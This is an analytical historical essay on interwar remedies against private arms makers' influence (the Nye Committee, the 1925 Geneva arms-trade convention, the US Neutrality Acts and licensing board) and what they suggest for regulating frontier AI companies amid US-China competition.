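# Interwar remedies for private arms influence and their analogues for AI firms

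## What private arms makers were accused of, and the matching worry about AI firms

Between 1919 and 1939, governments in Europe and the United States argued over what to do about private arms makers such as Vickers in Britain, Schneider-Creusot in France and Du Pont in the United States. These firms sold weapons, warships and explosives to their own and foreign governments. Critics held that the firms profited from fear between states and so had a reason to encourage it. Governments tried or debated export licences, compulsory registration, published trade figures, embargoes, limits on profit, rules on lobbying and state ownership. Some people now have a similar worry about frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. The United States and China treat AI as a contest, and a company that sells AI may gain when the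 contest speeds up.

The First World War made private arms firms far larger and more necessary. Just before the war, French state arsenals employed 38,000 workers and private arms factories employed 12,500. By 1918, according to the historian Jonathan Grant in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, private plants employed roughly 80 percent of France's 1.675 million armament workers. After the war, many people believed that such firms had helped to cause it, and the victors wrote this suspicion into the peace settlement. In Article 8 of the Covenant, the charter of the new League of Nations, the member states agreed that private manufacture of munitions "is open to grave objections" and instructed the League's Council to advise how to prevent its "evil effects", taking into account the needs of members that could not make their own arms.

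The article did not require anyone to close the private firms. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, made that point in a 1934 House of Commons debate, recorded in *private manufacture of and trade in arms* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The proviso about members without arms industries was awkward from the start because those countries bought from private firms, and closing the firms would have left them to ask foreign governments for the arms they needed for defence.

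### The charges of 1921

In 1921 a League body, the Temporary Mixed Commission, reported on the question. Lord Marley, a Labour peer, summarised its case against the firms for the House of Lords in December 1932. In his version, in Hansard (1932), there are six charges:

1. Arms firms fomented war scares and persuaded their own countries to adopt warlike policies, so as to sell more arms.
2. They tried to bribe government officials at home and abroad.
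3. They spread false reports about other countries' naval and military programmes in order to raise spending.
4. They influenced public opinion by controlling newspapers in their own and foreign countries.
5. They organised international armament rings.
6. They organised international trusts to raise the price that governments paid.

Marley wrongly presented these as the commission's own view. Simon told the Commons in April 1934, with the 1921 document in front of him, that the commission had set out considerations on both sides and reached no final conclusion. He also said he could find no reference in the document to anyone having given evidence (Hansard, 1934). He blamed the error on a widely read pamphlet by the Union of Democratic Control, a campaign group, which had printed the six arguments as conclusions and left out eight considerations on the other side.

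Simon spoke for a government that opposed abolishing private manufacture, so he had a motive to play the list down. But Mr Locker-Lampson, answering for the Foreign Office eight years earlier, had given the same account, saying that the document "merely tabulates the objections" without judging their force (Hansard, 1926). Simon also read out the commission's admission that it could not yet recommend either abolition or any particular form of control. The list is good evidence only of what people alleged in 1921. Evidence that the allegations were true has to come from the United States Senate, more than a decade later.

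### The Nye Committee

Public anger at arms makers faded in the mid-1920s and returned in 1933, when Germany walked out of the Disarmament Conference in Geneva. Popular exposés followed, and Grant credits them with spurring official inquiries in Britain and the United States. In April 1934 the Senate set up its Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry, known as the Nye Committee after its chairman, Gerald P. Nye, a progressive Republican from North Dakota. Between September 1934 and February 1936 the committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The encyclopedia entry in Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports* gives the number of witnesses as just under 200, including the banker J. P. Morgan and members of the du Pont family.

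The committee's great advantage was its access to documents, which it could compel firms to hand over. It could also compel witnesses to attend. In Hansard's *arms inquiry* debate of 1935, Marley compared it enviously with a weaker British inquiry and described forty to fifty investigators who seized company files before anyone could remove papers from them. The most telling evidence is therefore in letters that executives and salesmen never expected outsiders to read.

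Such letters need to be read with care. One American agent, explaining to his employers why he had lost a Polish order, claimed that the King had personally pressed the Polish ambassador to buy British. Simon called the story grotesque, and the agent is a weak source because he had a reason to make excuses for losing the order.

The Nye Committee's findings (1936) stopped well short of the popular theory. Its evidence did not show that wars had begun "solely because of the activities of munitions makers and their agents". It added that wars rarely have one cause, and that peace was not safe while self-interested organisations were free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". All the members endorsed these findings, though they disagreed about state ownership. Historians have been even more sceptical. Grant thinks the general complaints of bribery, corruption and a wish to keep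 factories busy may be accurate, but he finds the specific accusations often inaccurate or missing. The claim that Schneider's Czech affiliate Škoda had financed Hitler has never found support.

### Four channels of escalatory pressure

The charge that survives is narrower than "arms makers cause wars". It is that they create escalatory pressure, meaning anything a firm does that makes a state arm, or race, faster than it otherwise would. This pressure works through four channels: claims about a rival's threat, supply to rivals, opposition to limits, and the state's dependence on the firm. The 1921 list mostly concerns claims about threats, touches on supply only in its mention of rings, and omits opposition to limits and dependence. The Nye Committee found evidence of all four.

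Arms makers were accused of spreading alarming claims about rival countries. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese war scare. The newspaper that first ran the story had already discredited its source. Before the Washington disarmament conference of 1922, a Du Pont agent used an assumed name to write some of a series of news stories meant to convince Americans that Britain and France were building large poison-gas factories.

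Arms makers could also create demand without lying, by selling to rivals, because each sale was a threat that justified the next. A Boeing agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton, which was at odds with the recognised government in Nanking. He reported home that the deal was "quite a stimulant to the sale up here", meaning in Nanking. The Vickers agent in Peru, who had just won a very large order, boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much, and more modern, equipment. The president of Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, wrote that arming Peru would not give it victory and would tend to bring a conflict to a head, but his company made the sale.

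The committee found no record of any munitions company helping a proposal to limit armaments, but it did find a record of some companies actively opposing almost all such proposals. When governments began discussing control of the arms trade in 1924, the Belgian licensee of the American gun maker Colt suggested ways of "lengthening the controversies" and wearing out the officials in charge. An agent for American shipbuilders claimed credit for the failure of the 1927 naval conference in Geneva.

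Governments' dependence on arms makers is less scandalous and probably harder to cure. The War Department encouraged American firms to sell modern equipment abroad so that they would still be in business for the next war. General Ruggles thought it "vastly more important" to keep Du Pont making military propellants than to protect the secrets of their manufacture. The committee saw that the government would help to develop an improvement, then let other nations buy it to keep the manufacturer in business. Simon, who was defending private manufacture, conceded in the Commons that the armaments side of the British firms could not survive without foreign orders.

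The closest AI parallel so far is in claims about a rival country. Leading the Future, an American political action committee, raises money to influence elections. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the committee argues AI rules would stifle innovation and "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The reasoning seems to be that rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on.

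The resemblance to the Bath Iron Works has limits, because these words come from a campaign committee, not a company, and the reward is different. Bath's president wanted Congress to pass a naval bill, whereas the backers of Leading the Future want Congress not to pass a limit. The argument therefore uses two channels at once, since it warns of a rival in order to oppose that limit. The claim about China may be sincere, and it may be correct, but it would still fit the definition, which depends on whether the state moves faster as a result.

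For an AI firm, supplying rivals would mean selling chips, finished models or compute (the processing power used to train and run models) to an adversary or its allies. Dependence would mean that a government could not do without a handful of developers. Nearly all of these products are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military purposes, as did much of the interwar arms trade. The Nye Committee found that almost none of the American munitions companies made only military goods.

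The AI case looks worse in one respect. Arms makers in different countries often had market-sharing agreements. Clement Attlee of the Labour Party said that Electric Boat and Vickers divided the world between them. Ferguson describes AI companies as running their own race, inside and alongside the one between the superpowers. A frontier developer may push its government to move faster simply because it is trying to beat a rival company.

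### Whether firms or states drive the race

On another account, these accusations reverse cause and effect. States want arms because they fear their neighbours or covet something, and firms fill the orders. Even the industry's fiercest critics accepted much of this. "The arms industry did not create the war system," Engelbrecht and Hanighen wrote in *The Merchants of Death*, the most famous of the 1934 exposés. Attlee, moving a motion in 1934 to abolish private manufacture, said he was not arguing that arms makers were the sole or biggest cause of war. Simon emphasised fear, suspicion and animosity between nations.

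A letter that Grant quotes from Sir Basil Zaharoff, the notorious Vickers salesman, shows how hard it is to separate the two accounts. Eleven days before the Armistice of 1918, Zaharoff predicted that the new states of eastern Europe would arm before they did anything else, and that nothing could prevent it. In that prediction the demand came from the states, but he also wanted Vickers to arrive with bankers and offer each country its first public loan, from which it would pay Vickers for the weapons.

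It is just as hard to tell whether the industry shaped the American government's statements on AI or responded to them. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 described a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance". In May President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary government review of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Trump may have picked up this argument from the industry, or the industry may have noticed that it works on him. Ferguson leans towards the superpowers as the source. He proposes arms control between Washington and Beijing, and expects American companies to behave better once that rivalry eases.

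The right remedy depends on whether states or firms drive the race. If states do, rules for firms can make the trade cleaner and cheaper without reducing the number of weapons, because a government that loses its private supplier will make its own arms or buy them elsewhere. Only an agreement between states would then slow the race, and rules for firms would matter mainly as a way of carrying it out. Attlee's comparison with slums suggests a position in between. He argued that slum landlords did not create the slums but did get in the way of clearing them. This position fits the Nye evidence better than either extreme, since the letters provide strong evidence of obstruction and of selling to both sides, but weak evidence that anyone started a war.

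### Four questions for any remedy

Anyone proposing a remedy aimed at firms has to say which channel it acts on, who must comply, what must be observable, and whether it slows the race or speeds it up.

The channels of influence need separate treatment because a measure can close one and leave the others open. A ban on planting false news stories would have applied to the president of the Bath Iron Works but not to Boeing's representative in China. Other countries' compliance also matters because buyers can go elsewhere. Simon recalled that when Britain tried on its own to stop arms exports to the Far East, no other country followed. A rule that binds only American AI developers has the same weakness.

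Even physical arms shipments were hard to monitor. Attlee told the Commons that military aircraft had gone in pieces from Britain, Sweden and the United States to North Sea ports, where Germans had assembled them. Customs officers could at least open a crate, but model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can cross a border as a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

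A rule meant to restrain the development of arms or AI may instead speed it up. The 1921 commission warned that abolishing private arms manufacture might lead states without arms factories to build them. It might also lead governments to stockpile arms, since the law of the time barred neutral governments from supplying a country at war. Similarly, a rule that slows one country's AI developers might let a rival country relax, or might convince the rival that it can catch up if it hurries.

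## The 1925 Geneva Convention: arms export licences by treaty

The interwar governments made their most ambitious attempt to control the supply of arms in Geneva in early summer 1925. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1925) lists 45 participating governments, including the United States. After six weeks, the delegates agreed on a treaty, the 1925 Convention. It relied on export licences, which are government permits that a firm needs before it may send a listed item abroad. The treaty never took effect, but several governments later introduced much of its system under their own laws.

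### The treaties of 1890 and 1919

European governments had limited the arms trade by treaty before, but only in Africa. The Brussels Act of 1890 restricted firearms there to suppress the slave trade. Grant calls it the first major international agreement to limit arms trafficking, though arms control was not its main purpose. *Race, Sovereignty and Free Trade* (Cooper 2018) argues that governments carried out the Act more fully than historians have recognised, and places it within a wider effort to keep firearms from colonial subjects.

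The First World War left huge stocks of surplus weapons, and 23 states signed a much broader treaty at Saint-Germain-en-Laye in September 1919. The *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (UK Treaty Series, 1919) committed them to ban exports of artillery, machine-guns, rifles and similar weapons. A government could license exceptions only for its own needs or those of another member government, so countries outside the treaty could not lawfully buy such weapons from countries inside it. Members would also refuse licences to any country that rejected the "tutelage" of the power set over it. Each member would publish a yearly report on the licences it had granted, and a central office under the League would keep the records.

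The United States signed this treaty but declined to ratify it, and without American participation it never came into force. For a time the State Department did not answer letters from the League, according to The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament. League members concluded that no arms trade treaty could work without the United States and began again in 1923. They told the drafters to avoid "any clause which might render it difficult" for Washington to ratify. The Temporary Mixed Commission, which had tabulated the charges against arms firms in 1921, produced a draft in 1924. American manufacturers, including Du Pont, helped weaken the terms before the conference ended.

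### Five categories of goods

The delegates sorted arms into five categories and gave each its own rule.

| Category | Goods | Rule for exports |
|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons made only for war, such as rifles, machine-guns, artillery, bombs, torpedoes and tanks | Licence or approved declaration; governments are the only buyers, with three exceptions |
| II | Arms with both military and other uses, such as larger pistols and revolvers | Licence or declaration; private buyers allowed |
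| III | Warships | No licence; the seller's government publishes details of the ship and its buyer |
| IV | Aircraft and aircraft engines | No licence; the seller's government publishes quantities and destinations |
| V | Explosives and the remaining firearms | No formalities outside the special zones |

Category I was the central part of the treaty. Its twelve headings began with rifles and ended with a catch-all for arms not covered by the other eleven. Under the League of Nations text, the category also included spare parts and components, but only if they were completely finished and fitted nothing except a weapon of war, so an unfinished gun barrel was not covered.

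A member state could allow Category I weapons to be exported only to a foreign government or a public authority under it. There were three exceptions. A foreign arms manufacturer could import weapons for use in its own production, a rifle association could import rifles for sport, and an exporting firm could send samples to its own sales agent for demonstrations. In each case the importing government had to agree in writing.

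The rule for Category II was much looser. The exporting government had to issue or endorse a document, but it took no responsibility for where the pistols ended up or who used them. It needed the importing government's endorsement only if that government had given advance notice that its law required one. But if the size or destination of a consignment suggested that the arms were for war, the exporting government had to apply the Category I rules.

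### One shipment of rifles

Suppose a Birmingham factory agrees in January to sell 10,000 rifles to the Romanian army. Rifles come under the first heading of Category I, so the buyer must be a government. The Romanian government signs a written order, and the factory presents it to the British authorities.

If the order is genuine, the British authorities may issue a licence or approve an equivalent export declaration. Article 4 of the League of Nations text requires the document to describe the goods under the treaty's headings, state their number or weight, give the names and addresses of the exporter and the consignee, and name the government that authorised the import. If the factory sends the rifles in three ships, each consignment needs its own copy of the document or a customs certificate when it crosses the British frontier.

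Under the convention, if Britain exported rifles to Romania in February, it would have to publish the number and value of its rifle exports to Romania by the end of May, two months after the quarter closed. If Romania were also a member, it would publish the same rifles as imports from Britain, so anyone could compare the two figures. A private dealer in Bucharest who placed the same order would not receive the rifles.

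The procedure did not require anyone to consider whether Romania should have the rifles or how its neighbours would react. It was good at stopping smugglers, private armies and forged orders, but it did very little about sales to rival governments, which worried critics of the arms firms most. The Vickers agent who promised to sell Chile twice as much as Peru would have needed licences for both countries, and the treaty gave no reason to refuse either. Boeing's sale of ten aircraft to Canton would have needed no licence, because aircraft were in Category IV. It would have appeared as a number in an official return, up to six months after the quarter ended.

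Two general exemptions narrowed the treaty further. Article 32 exempted arms that a state sent to its own forces, wherever they were. Article 33 suspended the licensing and disclosure rules for shipments to any country at war, though the law of neutrality still applied. Member states would thus have supervised the trade closely in peacetime but stopped supervising sales to a country once it went to war. In February 1935, eight months before Italy invaded Ethiopia, an Italian delegate at Geneva raised the matter of buying arms from countries that were not at war, and the American delegate suggested considering Article 33 in that connection, according to the US State Department's *List of Papers*.

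### The special zones and the colonial motive

The treaty applied its strictest rules to "special zones". On land, these covered most of Africa, the Arabian peninsula, Syria, Lebanon, Palestine, Transjordan and Iraq. At sea, they covered the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden, the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman. The League of Nations text excluded Egypt, Abyssinia, South Africa and most of the North African coast from the zones.

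Inside the zones, officials would take custody of the weapons. Importers had to deposit their guns, at their own expense, in a public warehouse under official guard, and at least one of the officials in charge had to belong to the armed forces. Nothing could leave without the officials' permission. A private warehouse needed a single entrance with two locks, one of which only officials could open. Under the League of Nations annex on the zones, the authorities had to register each gun that reached a private owner, and only establishments they had set up could manufacture arms. Weapons for the territory's own forces were exempt from the warehouse rules. At sea, a naval officer could board a suspect vessel to check its nationality.

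These were controls on colonial subjects, and they explain much of the great powers' enthusiasm for the treaty. Grant finds that the colonial powers disagreed about much else at Geneva but all feared that the arms trade was loosening their hold on their empires. British officials worried particularly about surplus war weapons reaching anti-imperialist and communist groups.

The Qatar Digital Library's summary of a British file on the negotiations, *Arms Traffic Convention*, shows that in February 1925 officials preferred to put every country bordering India except Siam in the zone if Russia joined the treaty. If Russia stayed out, Britain might support Persia's request to be left out of the zone. By April the British government was ready to do so, and the summary gives the reason as strict regulation of the private arms trade from Russia to India through Persia. Officials also proposed dropping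 the word "prohibited" from the name of the zones to make the treaty easier for Turkey and Persia to accept.

Surplus rifles endangered the people living among them, so the colonial motive does not make the humanitarian one false. Cooper argues that good and bad purposes can merge in the same arms control measure, as in the earlier Brussels Act. But governments outside Europe could reasonably ask whom the treaty was meant to disarm.

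### The objection of the arms-importing states

Smaller states that bought their arms abroad, led by Greece, Turkey and Romania, opposed the controls as an infringement of their sovereignty and a threat to their security. Grant writes that they worked to make sure no agreement at Geneva would impede their ability to acquire arms as they pleased.

Their case had two parts. First, a country without arms factories would need a foreign official's approval for every rifle it bought, which the treaty did not oblige the official to give. France and Britain could equip themselves from their own factories without anyone's approval. Second, the quarterly figures would cover trade but not production. Romania's neighbours could see how many guns it had bought, while a producing state's output for its own army would stay secret. The drafters admitted this imbalance in Article 6, where they described the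 figures as a "preliminary to a general system of publicity for armaments", "publicity" then meaning official disclosure.

The producing states had a fair reply, which was that importers already depended on their suppliers' goodwill. English kings had been able to forbid arms exports since 1660, and any government could stop a particular sale if it cared enough. What a treaty would add was coordination. A buyer whom one country refused could normally go to another, and a common licensing system might one day take that choice away. Nothing in the 1925 text allowed the producers to refuse a buyer jointly, so the importers were objecting to what the system might become more than to what it was. I find it hard to call that unreasonable.<br>

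On 7 May 1925 the chief American delegate, Theodore Burton, proposed a ban on exporting poison gases for use in war. He conceded at once that someone would have to distinguish those gases from industrial ones, and that countries with no chemical industry would be unable to equip themselves under a ban. Brazil's delegate, Rear-Admiral Souza e Silva, said that equality required a second treaty, on the private manufacture of arms. States never concluded one, although in 1934 the United States proposed a draft covering both manufacture and trade.

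The delegates had dealt with hunting guns by putting them on a list, but soon saw that a list would not work for chemicals. Too many poisonous compounds had ordinary industrial uses, and chemists kept discovering new ones. The conference therefore gave up on controlling the trade in gas and instead banned its use in war, in a separate agreement, the Geneva Protocol. The Trench describes the Protocol as the League's only arms control agreement. It did take effect, but Italy broke it in Ethiopia within a decade of ratifying it.

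### Why the treaty never took effect

The 1925 Convention was to come into force four months after 14 states had ratified it. In June 1934, Anthony Eden told the House of Commons that nine states' ratifications had taken effect (Hansard, 1934). Several other states had ratified it on conditions that had not yet been met.

The conditions followed from the treaty's rule that any 14 states could bring it into force. In principle, all 14 could have been importers, with no large producer among them. A producer that joined early would have tied its own firms to licences and published figures while foreign competitors sold to whomever they liked. Each producer therefore had a reason to wait for the others.

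The United States waited longest. The State Department had the text in print by January 1926, in *Arms. Supervision of international trade in arms* (1926), but the Senate did not consent until 15 June 1934. Even then it insisted that the treaty should not bind the United States until it bound nine other producers: Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union. Of these, the Soviet Union had not taken part in the 1925 conference, and Germany and Japan had both announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League.

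A state can make a conditional ratification of this kind in good faith. If ten producers each promise to join once the other nine have joined, all the promises can take effect together and nobody has to go first. But any one of the ten can keep the other nine out by doing nothing. With Germany rearming and Japan at odds with the League over Manchuria, the Senate had in effect left the decision to the governments least likely to agree.

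The Senate also attached a reservation about the Persian Gulf. The treaty placed the Gulf in the maritime zone, where naval officers could stop and board suspect vessels. Under the reservation, as summarised by the Qatar Digital Library, American membership would not deny any right of sovereignty Persia had over the Gulf and its waters. According to the US State Department, Senator King proposed the reservation and the Persian Minister favoured it.

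Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, was dismayed and protested to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the Senate Committee*). He wrote that the Gulf was about 500 miles long and that eight powers shared its shores. Persia had no special rights there beyond the three-mile limit, and the search zone excluded territorial waters anyway. The Gulf's name did not make it Persia's, any more than the Indian Ocean belonged to India. Hull also argued that the other signatories would never accept the reservation, so it would postpone the treaty indefinitely.

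Hull was probably right about the other signatories, but the reservation was the smaller obstacle. Without it, the United States would still have been waiting for the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan. The Senate reconsidered the reservation in 1935. The US State Department's *Reconsideration by the Senate of reservation attached to consent to ratification* lists letters between Washington and the US embassy in Paris as late as July 1936, when the European powers were already rearming.

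### What survived in national law

Britain followed the licensing procedure anyway, under an order of March 1921 that banned the export of most arms without a licence from the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce. The Foreign Office decided each case in consultation with the armed forces, and the Board of Trade carried out the decision. A general licence allowed shipments anywhere except Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria, Russia, China and colonial Africa.

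According to Grant, British officials granted an average of more than 400 licences a year for war material between 1931 and 1937. They refused 27 in the whole period, or roughly one for every hundred granted, and Grant concludes that the system did not severely restrict the flow of weapons. The figures may understate the system's effect a little, since a firm that expected a refusal might not have applied. But the government also had a stake in the sales, because British arms firms depended on foreign orders.

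By the end of the 1930s, arms export licensing was normal in Belgium, Sweden, France, Britain and the United States. Grant counts this as a real legacy of the Geneva negotiations, along with the idea that governments should publish figures on their arms exports, as the League already did in year-books. But each government now licensed according to its own foreign policy, so a French licence did not depend on what the British had decided about the same buyer. Grant's five countries also do not include Germany, Italy, Japan or the Soviet Union.

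### Sellers outside an agreement

The arms embargo on China from 1919 to 1929 is the best interwar evidence of what happens when some producers do not take part. The United States, Britain, France and Italy agreed not to sell arms to any side in China, where rival warlords were fighting for control. They hoped the fighting would stop if nobody could equip an army. It was the first international embargo against a single country, and Grant judges it a failure.

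Many countries, most notably Czechoslovakia, never joined the embargo on arms to China, and their private firms made large profits there. Officials in France and Italy, which had joined, broke the embargo to get a share of the trade. The two failures probably reinforced each other. Sales by outsiders made restraint look pointless to the members, since the warlords were getting guns anyway and only the profits were going elsewhere. That experience makes it easier to understand the Senate's long list of producers in 1934, which included Czechoslovakia.

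### A treaty among AI-producing states

A licensing treaty for AI would have one advantage over the 1925 Convention because far fewer states have a frontier developer than had a rifle factory, so fewer governments would be waiting for one another to join. If the United States and China were the only producers that mattered, each could join on condition that the other did, and no third government could delay them.

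Whether the United States and China are the only producers that matter depends on how well the next-best supplier's product can replace theirs. A Czech rifle served a Chinese warlord about as well as a British rifle did. If a second-rank developer's model is nearly as useful to a buyer as the best American or Chinese model, that developer's government has the same reason to stay out of a treaty that Czechoslovakia had. If the gap in usefulness is wide, a treaty between the two states might hold for as long as the gap lasts.

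Importers and latecomers would raise the same objection as Greece, Turkey and Romania. A country that buys its chips, compute and models abroad would need a foreign government's permission for technology its defence and economy may come to rely on, while producing countries could train larger models for themselves without anyone's permission. The obvious response is to build a domestic AI industry as fast as possible or to encourage a supplier outside the treaty, and either would add competitors to the race.

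The producers could try to meet this objection with concessions. They could guarantee members access to models and compute on stated terms, or publish figures on their own development as well as their exports. They could also accept limits on what they build at home, which is close to what Brazil asked for in 1925. These limits would be the hardest concession to win, but they are the only part of such a treaty that would directly slow the two leading states. A copy of the 1925 Convention would exempt a state's own forces, so Washington and Beijing could license every sale abroad and still race each other at full speed.

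## The US Neutrality Acts: registration, export licences and embargoes

The 1925 Convention never bound the United States, but in August 1935 Congress wrote a similar licensing system into American law. The U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* (1935), usually called the Neutrality Act of 1935, created a permanent system of registration and export licences for arms firms under a new National Munitions Control Board. It separately imposed a temporary embargo on arms exports to every country at war.

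State Department officials prepared the legislation with the Nye Committee. The department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry* lists letters and memoranda on the legislation from February 1935 onwards, many of them by Joseph Green, who later ran the licensing office. President Roosevelt signed the Act on 31 August, but reluctantly, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Neutrality Acts of the 1930s*, because it severely restricted his authority over foreign policy. His government was happier with the licensing system. In a note of November 1937, printed in the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), the Secretary of State wrote that American law would now allow compliance with "practically all" of the 1925 Convention.

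### The Chaco embargo and the Curtiss-Wright case

Roosevelt and his predecessor, Herbert Hoover, had both wanted a different kind of embargo. In January 1933 Hoover's Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, asked Congress to let the President stop arms shipments to any country where they might encourage the use of force in a dispute. The President would have chosen the country and acted with other arms-producing states. Stimson argued that this power would help in negotiations, but Congress did not grant it.

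In 1934 Congress agreed to an embargo for one war, which Bolivia and Paraguay had been fighting since 1932 over the Chaco, the dry lowland between them. A League committee was looking for a settlement. *The United States and the Spanish Civil War*, an editorial comment of early 1937 in the American Journal of International Law, reprints the resolution of 28 May 1934. The President could ban arms sales to the two countries if he found that a ban might help restore peace and had consulted other American republics and secured their cooperation. Roosevelt promptly imposed the ban.

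Several arms dealers evaded the ban. Prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, the sales arm of an aircraft manufacturer, with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that the resolution was unconstitutional because selling to Bolivia was a crime only if the President chose to make it one, which meant Congress had given him its power to make law.

The Supreme Court rejected that defence on 21 December 1936 in *United States of America v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation et al*. Justice Sutherland reasoned for the majority that the federal government's power over foreign affairs differs in kind from its power at home. He argued that the President alone speaks for the country abroad and often knows things that Congress does not, so Congress may give him much more discretion there than in domestic matters. Later presidents relied on the judgment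 in disputes unrelated to arms.

The Supreme Court's Curtiss-Wright decision meant that Congress could give the President broad discretion over arms exports. But the 1935 licensing law gave him almost no discretion, and the State Department had to explain this to six foreign governments a week after the decision.

### The Munitions Control Board

The Board consisted of the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, the Navy and Commerce. It had to meet only once a year, and the State Department did the daily work. Congress authorised $25,000 to administer the whole Act.

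A company that made machine guns and sold some of them abroad had ninety days to register with the Secretary of State once the system came into force in late November 1935. It gave its name, its places of business and a list of the arms it made or traded, and paid $500 for a certificate that lasted five years. It then needed a licence for each export or import. It also had to keep records of its imports, its exports and what it manufactured for export, and let the National Munitions Control Board inspect them. Guns it made for the American army did not have to appear in those records.

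A company that failed to register risked a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison for those responsible. Federal departments also could not buy arms from an unregistered firm. This made the law easy to enforce against companies that wanted Army or Navy orders, but it had little effect on dealers who sold only abroad. Each year the Board sent Congress a report that named every registrant and gave full details of the licences, an early form of official disclosure.

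The President set the list of goods on the Board's recommendation. In the *Neutrality Act of 1937*, Congress tied the embargo list to goods of the same general character as those in the 1925 Convention. Aircraft, which the Convention had left free of licences, now needed them.

The most important clause of the 1935 Act limited officials' power to refuse licences. It provided that licences "shall be issued" to registered firms unless the shipment would break the Act, another American law or a treaty. Officials could therefore stop arms for a country under embargo, and the armed services could object to the export of military secrets. A memorandum by Green records that the War Department objected to the export of planes with a particular bomb rack and then changed its mind. But officials could not refuse a licence merely because they thought the sale would frighten the buyer's neighbour.

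### How much the Board could find out

The Board's first annual report, for the year to 30 November 1936, listed 149 registered persons and companies (Myers, 1938, *Administrative Investigatory Powers*). Anyone could buy the report (National Munitions Control Board, 1937) for fifteen cents. The State Department also issued monthly figures. American arms exports in January 1936 came to $4,217,814, TIME reported. In December 1939, the month after Congress repealed the arms embargo, the department licensed exports worth $35.3 million, including $15.1 million for France, according to a newspaper report from the time (*American Arms*, Papers Past). Officials had so little power to refuse licences that these totals are close to what firms asked to sell.

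They are not a complete record of what left the country. TIME's *The Cabinet Vimalert Affair* reported that most arms makers agreed small shipments constantly leaked out illegally. Some firms may also have stayed off the register at first. By July 1938 the government had 148 registrants in the aircraft business alone, nearly as many as in the entire arms trade two years earlier. Foreign demand for aircraft explains part of that growth. But in May 1937 Congress had also cut the $500 fee to $100 for firms with sales under $50,000 a year and refunded the difference to those that had already paid, which suggests the original fee had been a burden for small dealers.

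Myers thought that the Board could not check what firms told it and relied largely on "the courtesy and the candor of the registrants". Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Trade Commission, it could not summon witnesses, take evidence under oath or demand letters and accounts. It could inspect the special records that the Act required, but the firms wrote these themselves. If it suspected that they were false, it needed a search warrant, but it could seldom find good enough grounds for one in the records alone. Large companies with mainly civilian business could charge a secret arms shipment to another department. The law also did not require firms to disclose their owners, although the League's commission had recommended a register of shareholders in 1921.

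He was arguing from the text of a law that no court had yet interpreted, and his main example of falsified accounts came from a railway. He also conceded that the tax authorities, who had much stronger powers, could share information with the Board, since they worked under one of its members. Still, the Nye Committee had learned how arms firms behaved by seizing their letters, but the permanent body that followed it could not demand to read such letters.

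### The licence for Spain

Civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936. The 1935 embargo covered only wars between states, so American firms could legally sell to either side. The Roosevelt administration wanted to stay out of the conflict and asked them not to. When a dealer came to Washington for a licence, Green "would either wheedle or scare the applicant" into dropping the request, according to TIME.

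This worked for about five months, until Robert Cuse, a second-hand aircraft dealer from Jersey City, insisted on his rights. On 28 December 1936 the State Department licensed him to send $2,777,000 worth of planes and engines to Bilbao, a port held by the Spanish government. The cargo was poor military equipment. TIME listed 18 used sporting and commercial planes, 411 engines and enough parts to build another 150, and reported rival dealers' guess that Cuse would make at least $1.5 million. The department telegraphed its regrets to its embassies in France, Britain, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union and Spain. It explained that none of the exceptions in the Act applied, so the right to a licence "could not be denied".

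By 5 January the department had had to license another exporter to ship $4.5 million of war supplies to Valencia. Firms that had held back to support national policy probably saw less reason to do so once a competitor had ignored it. Congress passed an embargo that applied only to Spain on 6 January, and Roosevelt signed it two days later. The embargo cancelled the licences for everything that had not yet left the country.

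Dealers also had a possible route through Mexico, whose president announced that his country had sent Spain $1,465,658 worth of war material. In March 1937 American officials licensed six aircraft engines for a Mexican airline only after the Mexican government guaranteed that nobody would re-export them. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France* reported no evidence of illegal engine exports to Mexico since the war began.

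### The moral embargo of 1938

The department returned to persuasion in 1938, with better results. Japanese aircraft were bombing Chinese cities, and on 11 June Secretary of State Cordell Hull condemned the bombing of civilians. On 1 July Green (1938) wrote to all 148 registered aircraft firms that, in light of this condemnation, the government strongly opposed sales of planes that would assist such attacks. Because the request had no legal force, people called it a moral embargo.

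In January 1939 the Board announced that no aircraft had gone to Japan under new sales since 1 July, compared with imports worth $9 million in the first half of 1938. All but one company had complied, according to *Munitions Exports* (1939), a report in the Wairarapa Times-Age, a New Zealand newspaper. The duty to issue licences was still in force, so an exporter could have insisted on one, as Cuse did, even though the report called the measure a ban.

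Two things may explain why more firms cooperated this time. The register gave Green the name and address of every company he needed to persuade. Aircraft manufacturers also had more to lose than a second-hand dealer. The Nye Committee had found that aviation companies, unlike large firms such as Westinghouse and General Motors, sold most of their output to the military. Few would have wanted to annoy the Army and Navy over a Japanese order. If so, being their main customer gave the government influence over these companies that the licensing law did not.

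A moral embargo was also easy to extend or lift. Roosevelt extended it to the Soviet Union after Soviet planes bombed Finland in 1939. In January 1941, the State Department told the Soviet ambassador and the manufacturers that it no longer applied (National Defense Advisory Commission, 1941).

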